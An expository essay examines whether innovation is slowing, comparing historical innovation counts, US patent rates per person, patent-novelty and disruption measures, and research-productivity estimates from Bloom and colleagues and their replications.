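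Innovation per person differs greatly between countries. In the United States, the rate has risen steadily for two centuries, and in the late twentieth century it was about twice Britain's. Britain's rate rose sharply during the Industrial Revolution and has grown only modestly since. The rates in Germany and France fell noticeably after the Second World War. The paper gives the 50-year window in which each of 13 countries had its highest rate. For ten of them, including Britain, that window ends in the 1990s. Only France (1868–1918), Germany (1880–1930) and Spain (1450–1500) peaked earlier.

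A 50-year window could hide a recent decline, so a fair comparison applies the same windows to Huebner's fitted curve. The table shows the sum of his fitted events for the 50 years before each date, divided by the population at that date.

| | Huebner | Buera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Events or innovations | 7,198 from 1453 to 2003 | 54,079 from prehistory to 1999 |
| Scientific theories and laws | Included | Excluded |
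| Rate per person, 1900 to 1950 | Down about 17% | Up |
| Rate per person, 1950 to 1999 | Down about 45% | Roughly level |
| Growth in the 50-year total, 1950 to 1999 | About 1.3-fold | About 2.4-fold |

The last row follows from population growth. The world had about 2.4 times as many people in 1999 as in 1950, so keeping innovation per person constant requires about 2.4 times as many innovations. Smoothing therefore can't explain the disagreement. The two lists differ on whether innovation per person rose or fell before 1950, and on whether it fell afterwards. The American results also conflict with Huebner's second series, in which US patents per resident peaked in 1916.

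Part of the conflict may come from what each list contains. The model's instructions excluded scientific theories and laws, natural substances, named bridges and canals, and minor versions of products, whereas Bunch and Hellemans included scientific discoveries. Both counts could be right if discoveries became rarer while useful devices continued to appear. They could also both be right if major innovations declined while minor ones multiplied, since the Wikipedia list is much longer and presumably has a lower threshold for inclusion. Repeating the count with only the 7,000 most important Wikipedia entries would help test this second explanation.

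### How far to trust the Wikipedia count

Wikipedia has no page limit, which removes the most obvious source of a false decline in innovation. But it has other biases. For example, its volunteer editors write about what interests them, and they may well find programming languages from the 1990s more interesting than looms from the 1890s.

The researchers checked that the list contains well-known inventions such as the telephone and the transistor. They date one of their own examples, the high-pressure steam locomotive, to 1836, although Richard Trevithick ran one in 1804. Errors of that size wouldn't change a 50-year trend much unless most of them went in the same direction.

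They also compared countries' innovations per person with their patent applications per person from 1970 to 1999, and found a strong positive relationship. English-speaking countries did not have systematically more Wikipedia innovations than expected from their patents. Britain had about one innovation per 1,000 patents, similar to France, Germany and Italy, while the United States had between three and seven for most of the period from 1960. Italy in the 1960s and the Netherlands in the late 1990s had even more.

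This makes a general bias towards English-speaking countries unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a bias towards the United States. Such a bias would matter because the US accounted for about seven tenths of innovations in 1990 among the 63 countries in the researchers' model. If American editors wrote too many articles about American inventions, the measured world rate after 1950 would be too high.

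Patents are also the wrong check for Huebner's question. Comparing countries in the late twentieth century can show whether Wikipedia covers Italy as well as Britain, but not whether it covers the 1970s as well as the 1870s. Similarly, the researchers' finding that countries with more innovations in one decade tend to have faster economic growth afterwards suggests that the counts measure something real, but not that the measure is consistent over centuries.

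The model does allow for recency bias. If b is the multiple by which an innovation has to beat the previous best, the number recorded is proportional to

r = K b^(−θ)

where K is the number of technological fields and θ, which the researchers set at 2, determines how quickly larger improvements get rarer. They let r change over time and estimated that it grows by 6% a decade. On this estimate, the bar for getting into Wikipedia falls by about 3% a decade, so recent innovations get in more easily.

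Over five decades, growth of 6% a decade makes r about 34% larger. If the rate per person stayed level from 1950 to 1999 while the bar fell this fast, the rate at a constant bar would have dropped by about a quarter. The published range for the estimate, 5% to 9% a decade, gives a drop of 22% to 35%. The researchers don't make this adjustment to their world series. It would be a mistake to rely on it heavily, because they inferred the change in r from how well the model explains countries' output and innovation, not from reading articles from different periods. Still, their data are compatible with a moderate decline since 1950, about half the size of Huebner's.

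A constant rate of innovation per person, measured by a fixed standard for what counts as an innovation, would still be compatible with Kurzweil's curves. In this model, each innovation multiplies performance, as in the earlier example of a field with 70 innovations a year, so growth would speed up as the population grew, even without the feedback that Kurzweil proposed.

For the twentieth century, the Wikipedia count deserves more weight than Huebner's, because it is far larger and nobody had to leave out an innovation to save space. The evidence seems to fit a world rate that was level or moderately falling after 1950 better than a collapse that began in 1873.

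### When lists agree

Huebner's defenders can point out that his series matches several others. *Are we innovating less?*, a post by the British think tank the Adam Smith Institute, reports three comparisons from work by the psychologist Michael Woodley and calls the result "quite robust". Huebner's series has a correlation of 0.865 with an index from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which rates scientists and artists partly by how much space encyclopaedias give them, and 0.853 with an index that a researcher named Gary built in 1993 from Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. The third index also correlates with Huebner's, but Woodley made it by dividing Bunch and Hellemans's entries by the population of developed countries, so it tests Huebner's divisor but not the accuracy of their book.

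A correlation of 0.865, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect proportion, can't establish that these series share a late decline. They cover several centuries, and most of the agreement comes from the long rise before 1850, which nobody disputes. A series that followed Huebner's fitted curve until 1875 and then stayed flat would still have a correlation of about 0.91 with his curve, calculated by decade from 1455 to 1995. Real data are noisier, which would lower the figure.

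Woodley (2012) proposed in *The social and scientific temporal correlates of genotypic intelligence and the Flynn effect* that inherited intelligence in Western populations rose from 1455 to 1850 and then fell. He reported that two versions of this estimate had correlations of 0.876 and 0.866 with Huebner's innovation rates over 56 decades, and concluded that changes in inherited intelligence had driven innovation. The thesis is highly contested, and these correlations do little to support it, because any quantity that someone assumes to have risen until 1850 and fallen afterwards will match Huebner's rates about as well.

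Murray's index has two further problems as a check on Huebner. It stops in 1950, so it doesn't cover the half-century in which Huebner's rate fell fastest. It also rates individuals, and as teams get larger, encyclopaedia editors will find it harder to credit an invention to one famous person, so an index of famous people may fall even if invention doesn't.

Asimov's printed chronology covers more of the disputed period, but it agrees with the one Huebner used less than their correlation of 0.853 suggests. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Gary found a roughly fivefold decline in innovation per person over a hundred years in which the population grew almost fourfold. The yearly number of innovations would therefore have fallen by about a fifth, whereas Huebner's fitted number rose.

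Agreement among the lists would be stronger evidence if their compilers had worked under different constraints. Murray relied on encyclopaedias, while Asimov, Bunch and Hellemans wrote for general readers. All their books had limited space and drew on a shared idea of what belongs in the history of science. Wikipedia's editors partly share that idea but don't face the same shortage of space, and a count of their articles shows no collapse.

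## What patents show about the rate of invention

Huebner also used a series that didn't depend on anyone's list, US patents per resident, and read it as a bell curve that peaked in 1916. Two more decades of data have ruled that out, because the rate passed its old peak in 2013 and was about a quarter above it by 2019. It is much harder to say whether Americans had also become more inventive, because a patent in 2019 was not equivalent to one in 1916.

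### Patents per person since 1916

The figures up to 1985 in the table below come from USPTO's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), the patent office's yearly record. For 1916 it lists 43,892 patents for inventions, 3,767 of them granted to foreign residents. That leaves 40,125 for Americans, or 394 per million people in a population of 102.0 million. The figures for 1999 and 2019 come from FRED's *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), a Federal Reserve series that assigns each patent to the country where its first-named inventor lives. The populations are Census Bureau estimates.

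| Year | Patents to US residents | US population (millions) | Patents per million people | Share of 1916 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 40,125 | 102.0 | 394 | 100% |
| 1932 | 46,082 | 124.8 | 369 | 94% |
| 1947 | 18,522 | 144.1 | 129 | 33% |
| 1966 | 54,397 | 196.6 | 277 | 70% |
| 1985 | 37,866 | 237.9 | 159 | 40% |
| 1999 | 83,911 | 279.0 | 301 | 76% |
| 2019 | 167,115 | 328.2 | 509 | 129% |
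| 2024 | about 142,000 | 340.1 | about 417 | 106% |

The last row is an estimate. *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), counts patents by owner instead of inventor. By that count, Americans received 179,000 patents in 2019 and 152,000 in 2024, a fall of 15%. The estimate is the 2019 inventor count reduced by the same percentage.

The older rows are slightly too low, because the patent office's foreign column includes design and plant patents as well as inventions. The true rate was between 394 and 411 in 1916 and between 159 and 181 in 1985. The rate still passed its old peak in 2013, when it rose to 423 from 386 the year before.

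Smart said in 2005 that patents per person were back to 95% of the peak. In these figures, the rate in 2001, the highest recent year at that time, was only 78% of the 1916 rate, or 89% of the average for the 1910s. He may have counted other kinds of patent as well. But he was right about the direction, and the rate passed the peak eight years after his claim.

A bell curve that peaked at 394 in 1916 and passed through 159 in 1985 would have fallen to about 52 by 2019, but the actual rate was almost ten times as high. The series fit a bell curve poorly even before 1985. The rate was still close to its peak in 1932, fell by two thirds during the Depression and the Second World War, more than doubled by 1966, and then fell again. Huebner plotted averages for each decade, which smoothed out some of these swings.

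Gilfillan's earlier finding of a decline is just as fragile. He compared the years around 1880 with 1961, which fall on either side of the 1916 peak. He would have found a rise if he had been able to use 1966 instead of 1961.

The new data also give little support to accelerating returns. Patents per person grew by 29% between 1916 and 2019, about a quarter of one percent a year. Kurzweil's chart of total grants, *U.S. Patents Granted*, looks far more impressive, although he used the same patent office table as Huebner. Over the same period, total grants grew about eightfold and grants to Americans about fourfold.

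The rate per person has fallen by about 18% since 2019. A backlog at the patent office may explain some of the fall. According to IFI Claims' *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*, more than 1.2 million applications were waiting, 19% more than in the 2020 fiscal year. But Americans are also filing fewer applications. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports 270,295 applications from US residents in 2024, down 2.9% from the year before. That is 795 per million people, which is still high by historical standards. In 1921, a very busy year, the office received 806 per million, including applications from abroad.

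Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, counted about 325,800 patents granted in 2025 for inventions from all countries, up from 325,600 in 2024. If the American share held steady, the number of American patents per person hardly changed.

### Why a patent is not a constant unit

Patents per person can measure inventiveness over a century only if the average patent contains about as much invention at the end as at the start. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, doubt that it does, partly because the number of grants often rises or falls with patent rules and the patent office's funding. In 1979, for example, grants fell by 26% because the office ran short of money to print patents, then mostly recovered the next year.

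Courts matter too, because a patent is less worth applying for if judges are likely to strike it down. American courts were hostile to patents in the 1930s and 1940s, and in 1949 the Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson complained that the only valid patent was one his court had not yet got its hands on. In 1982 Congress created a single appeals court for patent cases, the Federal Circuit, which was friendlier to patent holders. In 1998 that court opened the way for patents on business methods, many of which use software. Patents per person began their long rise soon after the Federal Circuit was created.

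The typical patent holder has also changed. *The Rise of American Ingenuity* (Akcigit, Grigsby and Nicholas, 2017) matched inventors to census records and found that most of those living in the US in 1880 worked outside firms. Holding a US patent for its full term in 1875 cost only 5% as much as holding a British one, and inventors could apply by post. Companies now receive 85% of the patents that go to American owners, according to NCSES. A company can patent many variations on one product to keep rivals away, or collect patents to bargain with when a competitor sues.

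*Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Between 1976 and 2023, the number of US patents grew by 3.9% a year, while the number of separate companies, institutions and individuals receiving them grew by 2.0%. At those rates, patents per recipient reached about 2.4 times their 1976 level by 2023. The two series diverged mostly after 1999. Both include foreign recipients, so the results can't be applied directly to the American series.

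Patents granted to foreign applicants are the easiest problem to deal with, since Huebner left them out. Foreign applicants received about 8% of US patents in 1916 and 53% in 2024, so dividing total grants by the US population would credit Americans with many inventions from Japan, Germany, South Korea and China.

Changes in the courts and in the patent office's budget affect both the recent rise in the patent rate and the earlier fall. If judges who favored patents helped to triple the rate after 1985, judges who opposed them probably helped to lower it before then. Huebner therefore can't dismiss the rise as a result of legal or budget changes while attributing the fall to technology.

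Strategic filing probably explains only part of the rise since 1985. It could explain the whole rise only if the average patent in 2019 contained about a third as much invention as one from 1985. The 2.4-fold rise in patents per recipient makes that more plausible, although some recipients must have patented more because they invented more. Ganguli and colleagues cite research, based on how share prices react to new patents, which found that the average patent has become more valuable. This is evidence against so large a fall in invention per patent, but it isn't decisive, because a patent can also be valuable for blocking competitors.

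The raw count is good evidence against Huebner's claim that patenting was following a bell curve towards a limit. But I would put little weight on the 29% difference as evidence that Americans were more inventive in 2019 than in 1916, because the two years' patents are so different in kind.

### Counting breakthroughs

One way around the problem is to count only important patents. The usual measure of importance is how often later patents cite a patent, but this fails for older inventions because the patent office began recording citations systematically only in 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. By then, "Method of swinging on a swing", a patent granted to a five-year-old in 2002, had eleven, including some from patents about DNA-binding proteins.

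Kelly and colleagues used the text of the patents instead. They looked for patents that differ from what came before and resemble what came after, and scored each one as

q = F / B

where F is its total similarity to patents filed in the following ten years and B is its total similarity to those filed in the previous five. Elias Howe's sewing machine patent of 1846 is a good example. No patent from the five years before it was a close match, but sixteen from the five years after were, all of them for improvements to sewing machines. A patent for a petroleum lamp cover had seven close matches before it and five after, which is typical of a small improvement in a busy field.

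The similarity measure compares the words in each pair of patents and gives more weight to rare ones. A word's rarity is based on patents filed up to the date of the earlier patent in the pair. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor, for example, was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became common. If rarity were based on all patents up to the present, the phrase would count as ordinary and Tesla's patent would get little credit for it.

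The method recognizes famous inventions fairly well. On a list of about 250 historically important patents, the average one ranked above 74% of all patents by this score, but above only 37% by citations in its first ten years. Adjusting both measures for differences between years changed these figures to 78% and 70%.

"Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run" counts the top 10% of patents as breakthroughs and divides the yearly number by the US population. Breakthroughs per person were highest in 1870–1880, 1920–1935 and from 1985 until the data end in 2010. The first wave included the telephone and electric light, the second plastics and other chemicals, and the third computing, genetics and telecommunications. Huebner's 1873 peak for world innovation falls in the first wave, but his 1916 peak for patents falls between the first and the second. One would not expect a third wave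 if the economic limit were close.

The index seems to measure something real, since productivity tended to grow faster in the five to ten years after it rose. But the researchers subtracted each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents, to remove the effects of changing language and badly scanned documents. This also removed any change in quality that affected all patents in a year, so the index can't show whether the average patent got better or worse. And if the share of patents that stand out stays the same, the number counted as breakthroughs will rise with the total number of patents.

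Ganguli and colleagues reran the analysis and found that the results depended heavily on the divisor. With a word-counting method close to the original, breakthroughs per person rose sharply after 1980, but breakthroughs as a share of all patents peaked before 1870. With a newer language model, the results depended less on such choices, and recent rates were still high but similar to earlier peaks. That pattern fits a series of waves better than a long decline or steady acceleration.

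### The dispute over disruption

The average patent could still be getting less important while breakthroughs hold up. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the best-known case for this in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), using an index that Funk had developed with Jason Owen-Smith. The idea is that a disruptive invention makes people stop citing the work it was based on. The index is

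D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later patents that cite the invention but none of its predecessors, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the predecessors. It runs from −1, for an invention that people always cite together with its predecessors, to 1, for one that has completely replaced them.

Park, Leahey and Funk applied a citation-based measure of disruptiveness to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations from the first five years. Between 1980 and 2010, the average score for patents fell by 79% in computers and communications and by 92% in drugs and medicine, with the other fields in between. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. The average could therefore have fallen partly because ordinary patents multiplied, making the highly disruptive ones a smaller share of the total.

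Critics argued that much of the decline came from the data. Suppose five later patents cite only an invention, three cite both it and its predecessors, and twelve cite only the predecessors. The invention's score is (5 − 3) / 20, or 0.1. If the database is missing those predecessors, the three patents that cited both appear to cite only the invention, the other twelve drop out, and the score becomes 8 / 8, or 1.

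The patent data left out citations to anything granted before 1976, which was a serious problem. A patent from 1980 would lose many of its citations to earlier patents and look disruptive, while one from 2010 would lose few. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder calculated in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) that this omission explained 88% of the reported fall in patents' disruptiveness. They also found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980.

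Holst and colleagues raised a related objection in 2024. Papers and patents with no recorded references automatically score 1, and they are more common in the older data. Alexander Petersen and colleagues were concerned that reference lists have grown longer. In the example above, if longer lists raise the number of patents citing only the predecessors from 12 to 32, the score halves to 0.05, although the invention and its influence are the same.

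Park, Leahey and Funk had anticipated some of this criticism. Their original paper adjusted for the growth in citations and compared the real citation networks with randomly rewired ones, and the decline remained. In 2025 they replied to Holst and colleagues that the decline was still statistically significant with the critics' own data and correction for missing references. They added that the critics' dataset contained nearly three times as many papers without references as theirs, which suggested that its records were poor.

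That reply reasonably defends the claim of some decline, but a statistically significant fall can be much smaller than the one first reported. It also deals mainly with works that have no references, whereas the 1976 cut-off affects patents that have lost only some of theirs. The two sides had not agreed by 2025, and in 2026 Ganguli and colleagues were still suggesting that better measures of disruption could be built partly from text data. The 88% estimate is a strong reason not to use the original patent figures to support Huebner.

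### Inventions are growing less alike

On 14 February 1876, Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for a patent on the telephone. Competing claims like these were once common enough that the patent office had a procedure, called an interference, to decide who had invented something first. Ganguli and colleagues assembled records of these cases from 1838 to 2014. Interferences affected 2.71% of patents in 1864–1901, 1.43% in 1950–1962, 0.30% in 1980–1994 and 0.05% in 1998–2014, a fall of more than 98%.

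Changes in procedure and more careful drafting could explain some of the decline, so the researchers also compared the inventions themselves. They used a neural language model to turn the legal claims of each of more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023 into a list of numbers, so that patents with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then calculated the average similarity between patents from the same year.

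Inventions have grown more alike according to a standard word-counting method, but less alike according to the researchers' preferred model. Word counting has trouble with old patents because vocabulary changes, so it can treat a nineteenth-century "velocipede" and a modern "bicycle" as unrelated. The researchers tested the models to choose between them, and word counting came last on every test. One test was whether each model could pick out, from 96,580 pairs of applications, the 322 that the patent office had judged to claim the same invention. Others compared the models with people's judgments of patents from 1850 to 1975 and with the office's own categories.

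With the preferred model, average similarity fell by about 1.5 standard deviations between 1836 and 1980. It reached its lowest point around 1999 and then rose a little. That rise seems to come from companies filing many similar patents, because much of it disappears when the sample includes only one patent per recipient each year. Similarity also fell within individual fields, so the trend isn't just a result of inventors moving into new fields.

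Their explanation builds on the burden of knowledge. As it gets harder to reach the frontier of a field, an inventor needs a bigger payoff and looks for one further from competitors. The resulting inventions are more valuable to their owners but less useful to other inventors, who are working on different things. Patents with fewer close neighbours tend to have more inventors and a higher market value, which fits this explanation, though the evidence from citations is mixed. They attribute roughly 40% of the long-run fall in US research productivity to inventors spreading out in this way, but that figure depends heavily on their model.

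Inventors collide far less often, though one might expect more collisions if worthwhile inventions were running out and inventors were crowding into the few good areas left. This is some evidence against Huebner's economic limit, but his tree of technology offers a possible explanation, which is that inventors have finished with the trunk and main branches and scattered among the twigs. Similarity measures only how far apart inventions are, so it can't show whether they lie on new branches or distant twigs.

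The finding is harder to reconcile with Kurzweil's argument. The feedback he describes depends on inventors building on one another's work, and if they are spreading out, each invention helps fewer of the others. Technology could keep accumulating while the average inventor benefited less from it.

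## What to divide by: population, inventors or research effort

Gilfillan's figures had already shown how much the choice of divisor matters. Between 1880 and about 1960, American scientific output per person rose nearly thirtyfold while output per unit of research effort fell by more than two thirds. Both can happen at once because innovations per person is the product of two ratios:

innovations / population = (innovations / research effort) × (research effort / population)

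If a growing share of people do research, innovations per person can rise while innovations per researcher fall. Huebner found that innovations per person fell during a century when research grew from a rare occupation into a large industry. If his count is right, innovations per researcher must have fallen much further.

### World population and the composition effect

An average can fall even though everyone it covers is improving. The table uses hypothetical numbers and divides the world into a small group of inventive countries and a large group where few people have the schooling or money to invent.

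| | Population in 1900 (billions) | Events per billion people in 1900 | Population in 2000 (billions) | Events per billion people in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive countries | 0.4 | 40 | 0.9 | 44 |
| Other countries | 1.2 | 1 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| World | 1.6 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Both groups become 10% more inventive, but the world average falls by almost a third because the inventive countries' share of the population drops from 25% to 15%. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in the mix of people it covers.

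Huebner's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* acknowledges that fast-growing poor countries are a problem when dividing by world population, but doesn't estimate how much of the decline they explain. His fitted yearly count of events rose about 1.4-fold over the twentieth century. If all those events came from the inventive countries, and their population grew 2.25-fold as in the table, the rate within them fell by nearly 40%, compared with 62% for the world. On these assumptions, the composition effect explains a good part of Huebner's decline, but a substantial fall remains. Buera and colleagues gave a similar reason why their world rate stayed level after 1950.

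Average innovation per person worldwide could also rise as more people in populous countries get the chance to invent, even if no one in the older industrial countries becomes more inventive.

Dividing by the number of inventors leaves out people who never had a chance to invent, but it also leaves out researchers who tried and failed. Suppose 100 researchers produce 50 patents, each with a different inventor, and a generation later 100 researchers produce only 25. Patents per inventor is one in both periods, even though patents per researcher has halved. A measure of how hard discovery is therefore has to count the researchers who failed as well as those who succeeded.

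### Why GDP per person doesn't make the decline conservative

Huebner called population a conservative divisor because dividing by GDP per person makes the decline steeper. But the steeper decline supports the milder one only if dividing by GDP per person gives a relevant measure.

Huebner's ratio divides a world total, the number of innovations, by an average, GDP per person. If there were a second Earth identical to this one, the two planets together would produce twice as many innovations with the same GDP per person, so the ratio would double without anyone becoming more inventive.

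Dividing the total by total GDP fixes that problem. On Huebner's figures, world GDP grew about 36-fold over the century, so innovations per dollar of GDP fell by 96%. That fall means only that the world earned far more money per innovation. GDP grows partly because innovations make people more productive, so the more valuable the innovations are, the faster this measure falls.

Research spending is a more relevant divisor, but it has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 1,000 researchers raise productivity by 2% a year, and wages rise with productivity. After 35 years, the same number of researchers cost twice as much and still deliver 2%. Progress per dollar has halved, although the researchers are just as productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) therefore divides research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. The result, called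 the effective number of researchers, is the number of researchers the money could hire at that wage.

Huebner's point about education needs the same correction, since teachers' pay tends to rise with everyone else's. He cites a sixfold rise in American education spending per person, but spending as a share of GDP, which roughly allows for rising pay, grew 2.3-fold.

### From a count to a growth rate

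A formula generalizes the earlier example of a field with 70 innovations a year. Let A be the level of some capability, n the number of innovations in a year and q the fractional gain from each. After a year the level is A(1 + q)^n, so when q is small the growth rate is roughly nq. Writing n as the rate per person, r, times the population, P, gives

growth rate ≈ q × r × P

Growth therefore speeds up as long as q stays the same and r falls more slowly than P rises.

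Huebner's "level of technology" is instead the sum of innovations. The next table applies both assumptions to his fitted curve. In the last column, each innovation raises capability by 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Year | Events per billion people | Events per year | Yearly growth if events add a fixed amount | Yearly growth if each event adds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16.1 | 22 | 0.7% | 2.2% |
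| 1900 | 15.7 | 26 | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 1973 | 10.4 | 41 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 2000 | 5.9 | 36 | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 2.8 | 23 | 0.3% | 2.3% |

If each innovation raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage, the growth rate nearly doubles between 1873 and 1973, even though innovation per person falls by more than a third. Technology then accelerates for a century after the supposed peak and slows only when the yearly number of innovations starts to fall, around 1980. Huebner's curve implies about 1,300 innovations after 2004. Under his method of adding them up, they raise the level of technology by less than a fifth, but if each raises it by 0.1%, they multiply it by 3.7.

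The result assumes that innovations did not get smaller on average. Huebner thought recent innovations were more often minor improvements. If the average gain per innovation was more than about 30% smaller in 2000 than in 1900, growth was slower in 2000 despite the larger count. The count cannot settle this because it doesn't measure the size of innovations.

The table also doesn't support Kurzweil's claim that overall progress doubles every decade. Growth took a century to rise from about 2% to 4%, and then it fell back.

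### The growth equation

Economists combine research effort and the effect of existing knowledge in a single equation:

dA/dt = θ S^λ A^φ

The left side is how fast the level of technology, A, is rising. S is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only 1.68 times as much, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

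The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects further discovery, the point on which accelerating returns and the complexity brake differ. The table shows what happens when research effort stays constant.

| Value of φ | Progress with constant research effort |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Percentage growth keeps rising, without limit |
| 1 | Constant percentage growth |
| Between 0 and 1 | Each year's gain is larger than the last, but percentage growth falls |
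| 0 | Equal gains each year |
| Below 0 | Each year's gain is smaller than the last |

Kurzweil's model is the case where φ is 1. His first equation, dW/dt = kW, leaves out research effort, and his second, dW/dt = kNW, uses spending instead, with λ also equal to 1.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = θ S^λ A^(φ − 1)

If φ is below 1, the last term shrinks as technology advances, and research effort has to grow to compensate. For growth to stay constant, the two changes must cancel:

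growth rate of A = λ × (growth rate of S) / (1 − φ)

If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, for example, research effort growing by 2% a year sustains technological growth of 4% a year. This is exponential progress even though existing knowledge helps less than Kurzweil assumed.

φ can be well above zero while research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, is falling. With φ at 0.5, quadrupling the level of technology doubles the absolute gain each researcher makes but halves the percentage gain. The tools do help, just not enough to keep up with the larger base.

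### What Bloom and colleagues measured

Most growth models of the time assumed that a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed percentage growth rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by dividing growth rates by research effort, first for the whole US economy and then for particular technologies and firms.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures innovation across the whole economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labor and capital don't account for. It measures research effort by investment in intellectual property, mostly research and development, converted into effective researchers. Between the 1930s and the years after 2000, effort rose 23-fold, and research productivity, which is productivity growth divided by effort, fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since productivity growth itself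 fell by less than half. The 1930s were an unusually good decade for productivity, but research productivity still fell eightfold when measured from the 1960s.

The measure of effort is imperfect because it includes spending on music, books and films and leaves out foreign research that American firms use. A composition effect could also mislead. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* gives the example of an economy that adds industries while research per industry stays the same. Suppose an economy goes from 10 industries to 50, each with 100 researchers and 2% growth. The number of researchers rises fivefold while overall growth stays at 2%, so research productivity appears to fall to a fifth of its earlier level, although progress has not become harder in any industry.

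Computer chips are the best answer to this objection, because everyone involved is working on much the same thing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues added up the semiconductor research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, using patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. Between 1971 and 2014 the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold while the doubling time stayed about the same, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971. Other ways of assigning the spending gave falls in growth per researcher of 8-fold to 26-fold.

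Counting only Intel's research would give a 347-fold fall, mostly because Intel grew from a small company into a large one. It did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

Crops and medicine mostly show the same pattern. But research productivity rose slightly on one of the two measures for cotton, and for two categories of cancer research it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining.

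Among listed American firms, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. This is weaker evidence than the chip data because firms usually grow more slowly as they mature, whether or not ideas are running out. The sample also leaves out decades in which a firm's output shrank.

Chips can therefore improve at a steady exponential rate while output per researcher falls steeply. The same progress can be cited as evidence for Kurzweil's law, based on transistor counts, or for the complexity brake, based on output per researcher.

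### Harder in percentages, or harder altogether?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage. They call this definition convenient and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objected that innovation is harder only under this definition, and asked why it should be the benchmark.

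For chips, output per researcher rose when measured in transistors added but fell when measured in percentage growth. Doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971, while the percentage gain per researcher fell 18-fold. The study's estimates imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips, so the feedback in Kurzweil's law was strong but below the 1 his model requires.

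The implied φ for the economy as a whole is about −2.4, so even absolute gains are getting harder to achieve. Each doubling of the transistor count lowers research productivity in chips by about 13%, while each doubling of productivity in the wider economy lowers research productivity there by about 90%. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the technology advanced so fast, not because each step made the next much harder.

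Economists also dispute whether economic progress is exponential at all. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, argue that total factor productivity grows by roughly equal amounts each year. If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. This was 2.5% growth at first, but only about 1% sixty years later, when the level had reached 2.5. On this account, the productivity slowdown that puzzles economists occurs because equal yearly gains are a shrinking percentage of a rising total.

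The additive model forecast productivity ten years ahead more accurately than the exponential model. A test on US data began with a 90% weight on the exponential model, but by the end of the data nearly all the weight had shifted to the additive model. In a set of 23 countries, the exponential model's forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan also rose in nearly straight lines during their economic booms, while the results for China were ambiguous.

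But the steps have not always been the same size. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) dates changes in their size to the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and the later paper describes industrial revolutions as periods when the steps got larger. Linear progress whose slope increases every century or so can look exponential over a long enough period. One participant in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cited a critique which concluded that exponentials fit longer trends better in a fair comparison. In a later version, Jones and colleagues describe US growth as "conditionally additive", a narrower claim that allows the steps to change size.

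Additive growth would weaken Kurzweil's case more than Huebner's, because the broadest measure of productivity would not be growing exponentially. Research productivity would still have declined, because if the yearly gain has been constant since about 1930 while research effort rose 23-fold, the absolute gain per researcher has fallen by a factor of 23.

### Replications in Germany and China

American results might not apply elsewhere, so Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the firm-level analysis for Germany and China, the largest research spenders in Europe and Asia. For Germany, they used a survey from 1992 to 2017 that includes many small and medium-sized firms. For China, they used data on listed companies from 2001 to 2019. They measured output in four ways in each country, including sales and employment.

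| | Growth in research effort per year | Change in research productivity per year | Time for research productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.5% to 4.9% | −5.2% on average | About 14 years |
| China | 21% to 24% | −23.8% on average | About 3 years |

The German rate is close to the rate for the whole American economy, where research productivity halves about every 13 years. The German survey covered 64,902 firms, but few stayed in it long enough to analyze, so each estimate uses between 230 and 1,317 of them.

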